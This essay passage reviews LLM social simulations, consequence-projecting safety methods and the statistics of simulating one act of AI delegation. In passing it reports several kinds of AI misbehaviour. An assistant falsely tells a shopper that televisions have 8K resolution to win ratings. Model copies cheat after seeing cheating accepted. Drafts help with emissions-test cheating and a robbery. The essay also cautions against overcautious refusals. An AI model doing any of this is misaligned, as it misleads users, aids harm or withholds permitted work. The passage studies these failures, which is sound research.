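|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Instructions told agents to favour news that fitted their beliefs | No such instruction | Share believing the news fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies | Agents saw everyone's relationships | Agents inferred them from conversation | "Balanced" groups of three fell from 61% to 34% |
| Passing on a message | Instructions asked for the greatest possible accuracy | No such instruction | The message lost its meaning faster |
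| Following the majority | Agents read how many others had chosen each answer | Agents discussed the question | Agents changed their answers less often |
| Growth of a friendship network | Agents saw how many friends others had | Agents talked before choosing friends | A few agents still became far more popular than the rest |

The idea of balanced groups comes from the psychologist Fritz Heider, who theorized that people avoid combinations such as being friends with two people who are enemies. In the original design, agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning before deciding whom to befriend. In this experiment at least, the agents acted on their guesses about its aim. When the auditors tested the changes separately, hiding the aim reduced the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points, while adding interaction alone made almost no difference.

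*The PIMMUR Principles* reports that four effects became weaker and one held up. A third of the agents still believed the fake news without being instructed to be biased, and agents stopped following the majority only in some settings. These results are less dramatic than the paper's summary, which says that the reported effects "often vanish or reverse".

The reruns are good evidence that the original results depended on what the researchers had told the agents. They are weaker evidence that the redesigned versions are closer to human behaviour, because only data on people can show whether 33% or 56% is the better figure for fake news. A council should still watch for the same mistake, because if the instructions for its simulated residents mention that people often distrust decisions by AI, the simulation will show distrust.

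### The same persona as sentences and as a list

Even instructions that don't hint at a result can change it. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two copies of a language model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5.

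The persona described a strategic player who wants the highest long-term score, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behaviour and adapts to gain an advantage. The researchers wrote it as two sentences, as a list of four points and as a small table, using nearly the same words. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when given the sentences, 23.0% when given the list and about 97% when given the table. Each figure is an average over 30 runs, so chance can't explain the difference.

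A researcher might have reported that cooperation emerges among self-interested people if they had written the persona as sentences, but that it breaks down if they had used a list.

To see how much of this came from interaction, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs. One always cooperated, one never did, one chose at random and one copied the model's previous move. The table shows how many percentage points the cooperation rate changed when the researchers replaced the sentences with another format.

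| Model | List, against simple programs | List, against a copy | Table, against simple programs | Table, against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | 59 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | 43 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Interaction made the effect for the list larger in three models and smaller in DeepSeek. The increase probably occurred because each copy responds to the other. If one starts to defect, the other retaliates, and a small difference in the first rounds grows.

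Interaction can also hide a difference between formats, which is just as worrying. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated almost equally often with sentences and with a table, so a researcher who compared only those two games would have concluded that the format didn't matter. But against the simple programs, the same change shifted cooperation by 59 points on average. The hidden difference could therefore affect the result if the researcher later added a different kind of player to the simulation.

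A second experiment used a simulated social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on whether governments should regulate AI more strictly. Over 15 rounds, agents could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Rewriting their profiles from a list into sentences hardly changed how often GPT-5.2's agents took each action, but it changed whom they replied to and reposted. Contact between opinion groups rose by about 5 percentage points, and the network became noticeably less divided. Gemini's network changed in the same direction but much less, and the other two models showed no clear change on the same measure of division.

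All four models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may be less sensitive to layout. That would need to be tested, and researchers with limited budgets may choose cheap models anyway.

### Accurate residents in an inaccurate town

A simulation can get a community wrong even if each agent is a very good copy of a real person, because each agent's errors change the situation that the others respond to.

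Suppose 100 residents are angry about an AI planning system, but most will complain only if enough others already have. The first complains regardless, the second needs to see one complaint, the third needs two, and so on, up to the last, who needs 99. All 100 end up complaining. Now suppose a simulation copies 99 of them perfectly but has the second resident wait for two complaints instead of one. The first resident complains and nobody follows. The simulation predicts one complaint instead of 100, although comparing it with the residents one by one would show only one small error. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this argument in 1978, using a riot as his example.

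In a real town, several people would usually be ready to complain second, rather than just one. But simulated people tend to be too similar, so a simulated town may lack the few unusually irritable residents who start a wave of complaints. Simulated people's errors also tend to go in the same direction, because one language model usually plays everybody.

Even if agents copied residents perfectly, the modeller would still have to decide what they see and what they can do. In Ye and colleagues' simulated social network, each agent had a fixed chance of being active in each round. Raising that chance from 30% to 50% made the network more divided with all four models, though nothing about the agents' opinions had changed. In AgentSociety's experiment with angry messages, the simulated platform used a language model to inspect agents' messages. The finding that suspending accounts works best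 therefore assumes that a platform can recognise angry messages reliably.

For the council, the modeller could use a language model to estimate how a resident reacts, but would have to decide separately whether residents hear about their neighbours' refusals, how much an appeal costs and whether town hall staff answer letters. Widespread delegation to AI would probably change these arrangements as well.

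### Proposed standards

Ye and colleagues propose an audit card for simulations. Before running anything, the researcher writes down the claim and what would count as preserving it. The researcher then lists the choices that went into the simulation and separates those that correspond to something in society, such as who is connected to whom, from those that shouldn't matter, such as the layout of a persona. After varying both kinds, the researcher classifies the claim:

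- It is robust if it survives all the changes.
- It is limited in scope if it holds only under some realistic conditions.
- It is implementation-sensitive if choices that shouldn't matter change the conclusion.
- It is inconclusive if the tests were too few or too imprecise.

When the researchers applied the card to their own work with GPT-5.2, the claim that agents cooperate stably came out as implementation-sensitive. The claim that the social network forms an echo chamber came out as inconclusive, because they had not specified how divided a network must be to count as an echo chamber.

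A simulation can pass this audit and still be wrong, so Larooij and Törnberg want researchers to test the behaviour the simulation is meant to explain and compare it with data from people, as well as check robustness. These requirements are modest, but few modellers adopted similar standards when researchers proposed them for older agent-based models.

### Exploring ideas and planning an evacuation

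Supporters of these simulations can accept most of the criticism and still have a good case. A council can use some computing time to try ten appeal procedures on simulated residents, which it couldn't do with real ones. If simulated applicants find a loophole that the council's officers hadn't considered, the officers can check whether it exists. The simulation doesn't need to be accurate for this, as long as someone checks the results. Larooij and Törnberg, who criticize the method, also think it may be most useful for developing ideas at an early stage.

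They doubt that it can do much more at present. Schelling's model of segregation is unrealistic, but anyone can follow why the neighbourhoods separate. A model fitted carefully to data may be hard to follow, but people can come to trust it because it matches the data. A community of language-model agents is often hard to follow and also lacks the match to data that would justify trusting it.

Hybrid simulations could help with this. Some use language models for only part of the population and written rules for the rest, mainly to save money. A modeller could also write the appeal procedure and the council's budget as rules, and use language models only where residents have to read or write something. Critics could then inspect the rules, and repeated runs would cost less.

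Emergency planners at a university have used a simulated community to revise volunteer training and evacuation procedures. A team at Carnegie Mellon University worked with them for about a year on the simulation, which modeled a large campus gathering and eventually had 13,000 language-model agents. As with Nasdaq's model, it apparently helped them see which problems deserved attention, and it may have improved their plans even if real crowds would move differently. No real emergency appears to have tested whether a crowd would behave as simulated.

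## An AI that projects the consequences of its advice before answering

An AI system advising a council can't spend a year building a simulated campus before it answers. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries a much faster method. Its system drafts an answer, has a language model write out what might happen in society if someone followed it, and then revises the answer. Unlike the simulations in the earlier cases, it starts from a single request, as the council's AI would have to. It doesn't simulate individuals who meet or influence each other. It describes each projected event in a sentence about society, such as one reporting a rise in public concern about jobs.

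### From a draft answer to a revised one

The procedure has seven steps:

1. The main model writes a draft answer.
2. A projecting model, which can be the same one, lists events that the draft could cause, then events that those could cause, and so on.
3. It labels each event for likelihood (low, medium or high), severity (on the same scale) and time (within days, months or years).
4. The program ranks the events by likelihood and severity and keeps the top few.
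5. For each of these, a language model names the groups of people it would affect most, for better or worse.
6. The projecting model describes each group's likely concerns and experiences.
7. The main model rewrites its draft using this feedback and a summary of the most critical events.

The system can repeat the whole cycle. Sun and colleagues also trained the main model to prefer revised answers to first drafts, so that it could answer more safely without running a projection each time.

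Suppose the council asks the AI to draft all its planning decisions, and the AI agrees in its first draft answer. The projecting model might list three events: decisions arrive sooner, applicants copy the wording of successful statements, and junior officers write fewer decisions. It might then project that the third event leaves new officers unable to defend a refusal at appeal (medium likelihood, within years, high severity), and that the council loses more appeals as a result. If the program keeps this chain, it might simulate feedback from junior officers, as one of the affected groups, that they never learn to weigh a case. The AI could then revise its answer, offering to draft the routine decisions and advising the council to have officers write some of the others.

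The number of events grows quickly with depth. If each event leads to *b* others, there are *b*^*d* events at depth *d*. The table shows the total number of events up to each depth.

| Depth | 3 new events from each | 5 new events from each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 3 | 39 | 155 |
| 4 | 120 | 780 |
| 6 | 1,092 | 19,530 |

The search stops at a depth the researchers choose, or earlier if every new event has a low likelihood. They suggest cutting unlikely branches early to save computing time. But structural effects often lie several steps from the original request, and the first steps toward them may look unimportant, so this pruning could miss them.

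The likelihood labels are also a problem because each describes how likely an event is if everything before it in the chain has happened. If "high" means a 70% chance, a chain of four events labelled "high" has only a 24% chance of happening in full (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), yet the last event is still labelled "high". Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't model the uncertainty in these chains and that accurate probabilities would be hard to obtain.

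### What the judge preferred

To test whether the system detects harm that isn't obvious, Sun and colleagues built a set of 100 prompts about workplaces, schools, relationships and other everyday matters. The prompts contain no openly harmful request, but acting on the answer could still hurt someone. The system classified them over 20% more accurately than the comparison methods did.

However, the labelling of the prompts favours the method. A language model first wrote out possible long-term consequences of each prompt, and human annotators then checked whether these plausibly led to harm. The annotators also used their own knowledge, but the labels used as correct answers still came partly from the kind of projection being tested.

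The researchers then took 100 prompts from each of three existing safety benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the system's answers with those from other methods and picked a winner or declared a tie. The strongest of the other methods, on average, was multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model discuss the answer. The table shows the system's results against multi-agent debate. The remaining comparisons were ties.

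| Benchmark | Vicuna answers, GPT-4o-mini projects | GPT-4o-mini does both |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 92% won, 2% lost | 99% won, 0% lost |
| SafeRLHF | 76% won, 14% lost | 61% won, 18% lost |
| WildGuardMix | 54% won, 25% lost | 50% won, 39% lost |

Vicuna is a small open model whose makers removed its tendency to refuse requests. In the first column, its projections come from a stronger commercial model, which may account for part of the gain. The second column excludes that influence, and the advantage there is smaller on two of the three benchmarks. On WildGuardMix, the 50 wins to 39 losses could easily be due to chance. Sun and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's training already covers much of what the projection adds. All these models are several generations old, and a current one may account for even more of the consequences without being asked.

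The system did best on AdvBench, which contains short and openly harmful instructions that a model can refuse without foreseeing social change. Many of the harmful requests in WildGuardMix are embedded in long stories, which seem to make the projection less reliable.

Changing the order in which the program explores events made little difference. When it followed one chain to its end before starting another, it won 94%, 75% and 53% of the comparisons in the first column instead of 92%, 76% and 54%. This suggests the method is robust, but it may also mean that the particular events matter less than considering some consequences at all.

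### Checking the projected events

A judge that prefers the revised answer has not checked whether the projected events would happen. If the council's AI warned that officers would lose skill within five years, GPT-4o might rate the answer highly for its caution, whether or not the officers later lost skill.

Sun and colleagues inspected some projections for mistakes. The chains are supposed to get cause and effect right, but 71.6% of the errors found were causal inconsistencies, where one event doesn't plausibly lead to the next. Another 16.2% were logical, and only 1.4% were factual. These are shares of the errors, which may number as few as 74. Sun and colleagues don't report what share of the projections contained an error.

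The paper's only comparison with history uses the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A user leading a car company's engineering team asked for software that detects an emissions test and temporarily adjusts the engine to pass it. The AI's first draft gave instructions. The projected consequences included an official investigation and a public outcry, and the revised answer advised strongly against the plan.

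The researchers left out names and dates so that the model couldn't recall the case. But software that detects an emissions test is the best-known feature of the scandal, and GPT-4o-mini's training data almost certainly covered it. The plan is also plainly a way to cheat a regulator, so predicting an investigation takes little foresight. A fairer test would include plans that turned out well, because a system that predicts trouble for every plan would also have passed this test.

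*Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (Shu, 2026) describes a program that checks 96 public policies for seven kinds of side effect, such as people gaming the rules or costs shifting to others. The program found every important side effect because it named all seven kinds for every policy, which inflated its score. Only 42% of the side effects it named were on the list of important ones. Shu compiled that list, so the benchmark doesn't test the program against what the policies actually did.

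The projection in *Beyond Reactive Safety* also starts from one answer to one user. Most of the harms it tests for would follow from that advice alone, such as when someone acts on a bad suggestion about a colleague. But a town loses neighbouring towns to compare itself with only if many councils delegate. A user could put "every council receives this answer" at the root of the tree, but Sun and colleagues did not test such questions.

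### Paying attention without forecasting

The method can be useful even if its forecasts are poor, because a projection only has to raise an issue. If a council officer reads that new staff may never learn to defend a refusal, the officer can judge whether the worry is reasonable and ask for a safeguard. Nasdaq's president similarly got a list of things to watch from the exchange's model.

Research on simpler methods supports this view. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) finds that safety-trained models rely too much on the surface wording of a request and often fail to consider what would happen in the real world. Training them on examples of reasoning about consequences made them harder to trick and helped them stay useful. In *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), models listed possible harms, analysed their consequences and then answered within limits based on that analysis.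 This reduced harmfulness by up to 32% compared with asking the model directly. InvThink doesn't use a tree of social events, so much of the benefit of the longer procedure may come simply from having the model consider harm before it answers.

Raising an issue doesn't guarantee a better answer, though. In one failure reported by Sun and colleagues, a user planning to rob a shop asked how long his cousin should wait in the car. The projection correctly identified the people who would suffer, and the revised answer urged him to reconsider, but it then recommended keeping the wait as short as possible.

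An AI can also be too cautious. If it predicts a frightening chain of events from every request, it could refuse useful work or add so many warnings that the council stops reading them.

### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated consequences in training instead of before each answer. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If people rate advice before they know how it turned out, a model can get high ratings by making them too optimistic. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a model trained on immediate ratings falsely claims that two of the three televisions have it.

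In the new method, called simulated hindsight, a simulated customer decides what to buy and a language model simulates the result. The evaluator rates the advice only after that. In the main experiments, the evaluator was also a language model. After training with this method, the assistant correctly stated that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people in an imaginary shop. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the feature the customer needed, and up to 1 if it had the feature at the lowest available price. Buying nothing scored 0.

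| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence because it comes from real people's choices, but the outcome was a fact in a product table, which is far easier to simulate than the effect of AI on a profession. The assistants were also small models from 2023 and 2024.

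According to the theory behind the method, an imperfect simulation can still help if the simulating model doesn't see how the assistant promotes its advice. The simulation's mistakes then don't depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant can't get a better rating by exaggerating the benefits. This argument doesn't apply to Sun and colleagues' system, because its projecting model reads the draft answer. A draft that promises the council faster decisions and happier residents could therefore make the projection more optimistic.

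### Comparing projections with outcomes

In AI research, a world model is a program that predicts how an action will change a situation. A social world model predicts how people will react. *Social World Models* (2025) proposes a method called Foresee and Act, in which an agent predicts one reaction to its planned action and then refines the action. The researchers limited the prediction to one step, partly because errors accumulate over longer chains.

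*Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) adds the probabilities that Sun and colleagues' tree lacks. In its example, a seller can ask for $90, which the buyer has a 60% chance of accepting, or $80, which the buyer has a 90% chance of accepting. The expected revenue is $54 at the higher price and $72 at the lower one. A model that returned only the most likely reaction would predict a sale at either price and choose $90.

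Pham and colleagues trained a small model on 50 simulated continuations of each action. Agents that consulted it did better on 13 of 15 measures than agents using any of the other methods. But language models played every buyer, colleague and opponent, and the researchers haven't tested the model with people. It is also unknown whether its stated probabilities match actual frequencies.

Other projects from 2026 do compare predictions with real events. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) predicted how prices on the betting markets Kalshi and Polymarket would move the day after a piece of news. These prices reflect how likely traders think an event is. The test period began after the underlying language model was released, so the model couldn't have memorised the prices.

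Across all the Kalshi cases, the model correctly predicted the direction of the price change 58.9% of the time, compared with 56.4% for GPT-5.5. In cases where news explained the change, the figures were 84.5% and 71.1%, but another language model had picked out those cases after seeing the price change, which a forecaster can't do. The model can also estimate the effect of a hypothetical event, such as a new policy, but there is no later price to check that estimate against.

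In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) disguised past events more thoroughly than Sun and colleagues did. They changed the names and shifted the dates in the records of five real events, including a dispute over tariffs, then asked three language models to identify each one. They kept an event only when none of the three could confidently name it. The models being tested read the first part of each record and predicted the rest. GPT-5.5 scored 75 out of 100, where trivial guessing scores about 50. A forecasting program that simulates a social network did no better than the language model it was built on.

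*Augur* (2026) tests more directly whether a simulation improves a prediction. Language models predicted the outcomes of 50 decisions, once from the title alone and once with a simulation of people's reactions over time. The threshold for counting the simulation as helpful, set in advance, was an average gain of six percentage points, and the simulation did not reach it. It helped most when the title gave the model the least information. The council's question may be such a case, which is a reason to run the test but not evidence that a simulation would help.

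None of these comparisons can show what would have happened without the action, but a computer game can, because researchers can restart it from the same point. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a strategy game in which simulated civilisations trade and fight. The researchers changed one thing in a saved game, such as a civilisation's treasury, and played on with and without the change. They asked eleven language models to predict the difference.

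Most of the models predicted the direction better than chance but got the size badly wrong. Li and colleagues score size as follows:

score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds two cities and the model predicts five, the score is 1 − 3/2, or −0.5. Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 in the main setting, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. The models' predictions shifted about as much for changes that should hardly matter as for substantive ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 when it also had tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, but no such manual exists for society.

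GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did better on new economic experiments. But long chains of social events seem more like the game than like those experiments, because each event changes the situation for the next.

Even so, the models' advice sometimes helped a player. Claude Opus 5 advised spending the remaining gold on one well-placed defender, which saved two cities. But GPT-5.6 Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the player's research suffered.

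Nobody appears to have checked an AI's projections of the consequences of its advice against what happened after people followed it. A company could begin to do so with the labels in Sun and colleagues' system, by storing each projected event with its likelihood and time and checking after a few days or months whether it had occurred. If only 30% of the events labelled "high" occurred, the company could correct the labels. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the highest of its three levels of world model for systems that revise themselves when their predictions fail. The council could check projections about faster decisions within months, but checking those about officers' skill would take years.

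## What a simulation can say about one act of delegation

Suppose the council's AI had a good simulation of the English planning system and had to decide whether to draft this one council's decisions. It could run the simulation once with the council delegating and once without, then compare the results.

This only works if the simulation is detailed enough to include the council as a separate actor. In the OECD forecasts by Wiese and colleagues, one simulated actor stands for 1,000 real ones. At that scale, England's few hundred planning authorities would make up less than one actor, so they could only delegate together or not at all. The modeller could instead scale the change down and apply it to a larger actor. But employers in these models typically hire whole workers, so a change worth a hundredth of a job would usually be rounded down to nothing and occasionally up to an entire job.

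Faster software can remove this limit. The program by Meligrana and colleagues can simulate Austria with about 8,000 actors or with about 8 million, roughly one for each person and firm. But including an actor for every council only helps if the modelled councils make decisions they could delegate, and the public bodies in the simulated Austria don't decide planning applications.

### Eight runs or eight trillion

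Chance makes every run turn out differently, so the AI has to compare averages. Suppose it makes *n* runs with the delegation and *n* without it. These two sets of runs are the arms of the comparison. If the results of single runs have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *s*·√(2/*n*), which is its typical error due to chance. By a common rule of thumb, a difference *d* is worth taking seriously if it is at least twice its standard error. Setting *d* = 2*s*·√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives the number of runs in each arm:

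*n* = 8(*s*/*d*)²

Suppose councils hand a million planning decisions to AI, and this lowers the share of officers who can defend a refusal at appeal by one percentage point. Suppose *s* is also one point. If every decision contributes equally, the formula gives:

| Decisions that differ between the arms | Effect in points | Runs in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 8 |
| 1,000 (one council for a year) | 0.001 | 8 million |
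| 1 | 0.000001 | 8 trillion |

Even these numbers of runs are too low to detect the effect reliably. If the true effect is exactly two standard errors, the measured difference will fall below that threshold by chance about half the time, and the AI will miss the effect. Detecting it four times out of five takes about twice as many runs.

### Giving both arms the same luck

Much of the variation between runs has nothing to do with the delegation. A large builder might go bankrupt in one run and not in the next. The AI would need fewer runs if the same accidents happened in both arms. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, start from the variance of the difference between two results, *X* and *Y*:

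var(*X* − *Y*) = var(*X*) + var(*Y*) − 2·cov(*X*, *Y*)

The last term, the covariance, is large when *X* and *Y* rise and fall together. If both have a standard deviation of *s* and their correlation is ρ, the number of runs needed in each arm falls to 8(1 − ρ)(*s*/*d*)². A correlation of 0.99 cuts the number of runs a hundredfold.

Suppose 1,000 applicants are refused, and each has a 30% chance of appealing if an officer wrote the refusal and a 31% chance if an AI did. On average, the AI causes ten more appeals. A program simulates this with one officer run and one AI run, giving each applicant a random number between 0 and 1. She appeals if her number is below 0.30 in the officer run or below 0.31 in the AI run. If the program draws new numbers for each run, the difference in appeals has a standard deviation of about 21, so many comparisons will show fewer appeals with the AI. If each applicant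 keeps the same number in both runs, only those with numbers between 0.30 and 0.31 behave differently. The difference still averages ten, but its standard deviation is only about 3 and it can't be negative.

Modellers usually try to isolate the effect of an intervention by starting the runs with and without it from the same random seed. In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain why this fails, with the example of an ineffective vaccine. The program draws its random numbers in order from one sequence, and for each vaccinated person it draws an extra number to check whether the vaccine protected them. The vaccine never protects anyone, but after the first extra draw, every event gets a number that would otherwise have gone to a different event. People fall ill, recover and meet each other at different times, although nothing about the disease has changed.

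Buffalo and colleagues instead calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as a particular applicant's decision about whether to appeal in March. The same event then gets the same number whatever happened before it. Klein and colleagues get a similar result by giving each kind of decision its own sequence of random numbers and each person a place in that sequence.

Matching the random numbers helps less as the effects of a change spread. Klein and colleagues simulated a five-year extension of a male circumcision programme against HIV. Compared with the usual practice of sharing only the seed, their method needed 24 times fewer runs to estimate the number of infections prevented at five years, 2.3 times fewer at 20 and 1.4 times fewer at 50, because by then the programme had affected most of the simulated people. If officers lose their skills over decades, and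 this changes whom councils hire and how applicants behave, matching the random numbers will help least with the effects the council most needs to know about.

The method saves more runs when the change being simulated is small. In a simulated epidemic, it cut the number of runs more than tenfold when 5% of people received a vaccine, but by only about 20% when 90% did. This is encouraging for simulating a single act of delegation, which is the smallest possible change.

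How much matching the runs helps also depends on how the act affects the outcome. If each decision handed to AI lowers the outcome by exactly a millionth of a point in every run, one perfectly matched pair of runs will show it. Now suppose each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of lowering the outcome by a whole point and otherwise changes nothing. The average effect is the same, but nearly every pair will show no difference, and the AI will need about four million pairs to detect it.

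Some events also have no match in the other arm. If an officer leaves the profession because of the AI, the decisions he would have made later exist in only one arm. Language-model residents add another difficulty, because a small change in what they read may change their replies even if the random numbers stay the same.

More runs don't reduce errors in the model. If it assumes that officers lose skill twice as fast as they really do, even eight trillion runs will give a precise but wrong answer. When the AI subtracts one arm from the other, some errors cancel, such as a constant overestimate of the number of appeals, but errors in how people respond to the delegation remain. If the residents are simulated with language models, rewriting a persona as a list can change the result far more than one decision would.

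### One decision near a threshold

The AI could avoid most of this by estimating the effect of a policy that covers a million decisions, since eight runs per arm would be enough to detect it. It could then divide that effect by a million to estimate what one decision contributes.

This division seems wrong if the effect comes in a single jump. Suppose nothing changes until a certain number of decisions has gone to AI, at which point the last training course for planning officers closes and the outcome falls by one point. Of the million decisions, only the one that reaches that number has any effect.

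But if the threshold could equally well lie anywhere among the million decisions, each has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing it. Its expected effect is 1/1,000,000 × 1 point, which equals the average effect. If the threshold were known to lie within the next 1,000 decisions, each of those would have a one-in-1,000 chance of crossing it, and its expected effect would be 1,000 times larger. If the threshold were known to lie elsewhere, their expected effect would be zero. A model that could locate the threshold this precisely would be very useful. If 1,000 councils each had 1,000 decisions to make, it could be used to identify the one council that ought to stop, and the other 999 could go ahead.

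In 2011 the philosopher Shelly Kagan applied similar reasoning to whether buying one chicken makes a difference when a shop orders them in batches. Another philosopher, Mark Budolfson, objected that supply chains contain slack, so a shopper may have good reason to think she is nowhere near a threshold. This could also be true of planning. If councils recruit more trainees whenever experienced officers become scarce, they may keep the course open, and one more decision would then have less than the average effect. But this correction won't happen if nobody notices the shortage until the course is about to close.

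To place the threshold within 1,000 decisions out of a million, a model would have to be accurate to 0.1%, and the count of decisions AI had already taken would have to be equally accurate. None of the models in the earlier cases is nearly that accurate. In Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill loss, halving the speed at which unused skill fades moved the threshold for the same officer from about 24% delegation to above 35%. An uncertainty of that size would leave at least 110,000 of the million decisions as candidates. The expected effect of any one of them would be at most about nine times the average, rather than 1,000 times.

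### Whether copies can decide as one

People disagree about whether a single copy of the AI is entitled to consider the policy-level question. When the copy advising one council declines, this doesn't cause the copy advising the next council to decline, so someone who counts only what an act causes would credit the first copy with only the effect of one council's decisions.

The usual reply is that both answers come from the same trained network, so if something in the request leads one copy to decline, it will probably lead the other to decline too. One copy will therefore hardly ever decline while all the others accept. Decision theorists have disagreed about such cases for decades, but the AI's developer can ask the policy-level question on either view, because a rule that the developer puts into the training or the instructions does cause every copy to act on it. I think this makes it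 mainly a question for developers.

In practice, copies act alike only in similar circumstances. In Vaid's experiments, most copies cheated after seeing a cheat accepted, but hardly any did after seeing only honest work. Two councils might make the same request with different documents attached and get different answers, so a policy may cover fewer cases than it seems to.

The effect of a policy is also smaller than the number of requests suggests. Suppose the AI would normally accept 90% of a million requests to draft a decision, and a new rule would reduce this to 20%. The AI would then accept 700,000 fewer requests. If half of these go to another company's AI, the rule prevents only 350,000 delegations, and the effect in the example is 0.35 points. The AI would need about 65 runs in each arm to detect it, which is still easy to run for most models.

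A simulation could also miss the best policy if it tests only what happens when every copy accepts or every copy declines. Officers may lose their skill if all the copies accept, and residents wait longer for decisions if all the copies decline. Letting AI draft a third of the decisions might be better than either. Each copy could follow such a policy without knowing what the others are doing, for example by drafting routine approvals and leaving contested cases to officers. A simulation could compare several such rules, provided it represented which cases officers learn from.

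### Derivatives and trained approximations

An AI can use a technique called automatic differentiation to find the effect of a very small change without subtracting one run from another. A simulation is a long series of simple calculations, and the technique applies the chain rule from calculus to each of them while the program runs. The result is a derivative, the change in the outcome per unit of change in an input. If the derivative of officers' employment with respect to the share of decisions delegated is −2,000 posts, raising the share by a millionth removes 0.002 of a post.

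Meligrana and colleagues rewrote parts of their software so that it can calculate derivatives for all 106,955 of the Austrian model's parameters at once, in about the time it takes for a single one. Estimating the derivatives by subtraction requires two short runs per parameter, one with a slightly higher value and one with a slightly lower value. This takes about a minute for 1,000 parameters, so it would take nearly two hours for all of them. At the same rate of about 2,000 runs a minute, eight trillion runs would take about 7,600 years.

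Subtraction also becomes unreliable as the simulated period gets longer. Meligrana and colleagues used both subtraction and automatic differentiation to search for the parameters that make Austria's economy grow fastest. Over one quarter, both methods led to growth of about 122%, provided the change used for subtraction was suitably small. Over four quarters, automatic differentiation reached about 150%, but subtraction reached only 40% to 73%, even with the same random seed in both runs and extra numerical precision.

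The difference arises because hiring changes in whole jobs. If a tiny rise in a tax rate makes one firm hire one worker fewer, dividing that lost job by the tiny tax change gives an enormous estimated effect. If no firm changes its hiring, the same calculation gives almost zero. Each additional quarter adds more decisions that could change.

Automatic differentiation avoids these wild results by following only what happened in the run, so it ignores the jumps. In the training course example, the derivative would be zero in every run, because an infinitely small change almost never crosses a threshold, even though the correct average is a millionth of a point per decision. The method therefore suits gradual effects, but it can miss the entire effect of an act that matters only by pushing something past a threshold.

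Meligrana and colleagues acknowledge that their derivatives can be biased for this reason, but they consider the bias small in their model, partly because the search kept improving growth in new runs. This improvement is evidence that the derivatives point in roughly the right direction, but it is weaker evidence that they have the right size, which someone needs to know to weigh a single act.

Another shortcut is to train a neural network on earlier runs and use it instead of the simulation. Lopes Alves and colleagues used a network to calibrate the labour-market model. Once trained, it needs no new runs, but it infers parameters from results. The council would need a network that predicts the likely result from the share of decisions delegated. That network could produce a prediction almost immediately, even if each of the original runs had taken hours.

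But such a network only approximates the simulation. If it is typically off by 0.1 points, it can help assess a policy that changes the outcome by one point, but not a decision that changes it by a millionth of a point. It may also smooth out a sharp threshold, and it has little relevant data if a council's request is unlike anything in its training runs.

Both shortcuts reproduce the model's errors. The labour-market model holds the total number of jobs constant, so the derivative of that number with respect to automation is zero, whatever AI does to real employment. A network trained on the model's runs would also learn that automation has no effect on the total.

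### Who runs the simulation

An AI could get its answer by running an existing simulation for each task, writing its own model, or consulting results its developer had prepared for whole classes of tasks.

The time and money needed to run a simulation for each task depend mostly on whether it uses a language model. Sixteen short runs of the Austrian model would take about half a second. A simulated community the size of Larooij and Törnberg's example would have 100 agents and make 100,000 calls to a language model. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A token is usually a word or part of one. If each call uses 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, one run costs $1,200, and all sixteen runs, eight in each arm, cost $19,200. If each reply takes two seconds and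 all the agents and runs operate in parallel, the simulation finishes in about half an hour.

| | Simulation for each task | Model written by the AI | Developer's prepared results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per request | Under a second with simple rules, about half an hour with language models | Probably hours, and longer if people check the model | Almost none |
| Cost | Up to about $19,000 per request in the example | The runs, plus writing and checking the model | High at first, then very little per request |
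| Who chooses the inputs | The AI, using what the council tells it | The AI | The developer |
| How someone could get a desired answer | Trying different set-ups until one gives it | Leaving out the cause of the harm | Choosing favourable assumptions, or describing a request as a safer kind |

Sun and colleagues' projection is a form of the first arrangement that takes far fewer resources, but it produces a list of possible events instead of a measured difference.

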